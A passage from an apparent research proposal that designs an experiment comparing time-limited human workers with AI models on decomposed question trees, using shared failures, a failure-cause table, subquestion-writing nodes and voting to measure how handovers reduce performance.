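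Matching total scores would not be enough to show a resemblance. Suppose people given ten minutes and one of the models both fail on 30 of the 100 nodes, counting a node as failed if most attempts at it fail. If their failures were unrelated, they would share about nine by chance. Judging the overlap also requires comparing two groups of ten-minute people, because they wouldn't fail on identical nodes either. If two such groups share 20 failures, a model that shares 19 with each group resembles them about as closely as they resemble each other, while a model that shares 10 is close to chance and matches them only in total score.

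The pattern of failures would also help to separate the causes:

| Who fails on a node | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Everyone, including people with 60 minutes | The page lacks something the worker needs |
| People with 2 minutes, but not people with 60 or the models | Hurry |
| People at every time budget and weak models, but not strong models | Missing knowledge or skill |
| Models only | Common sense that the page leaves unstated |

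Some nodes should ask the worker to write subquestions rather than answer a question. The experimenter would give these subquestions to a fixed group of other workers and judge the subquestions by how well the group could answer the original question. Otherwise the workers would never have to find the strategy, just as they never had to in the million-move puzzle.

Each type of worker would then run the complete trees, passing its own answers up from node to node. The drop from the fixed-page scores would measure how much the handovers reduce performance, and a second run with a vote at every node would show how much of that loss checking can prevent.
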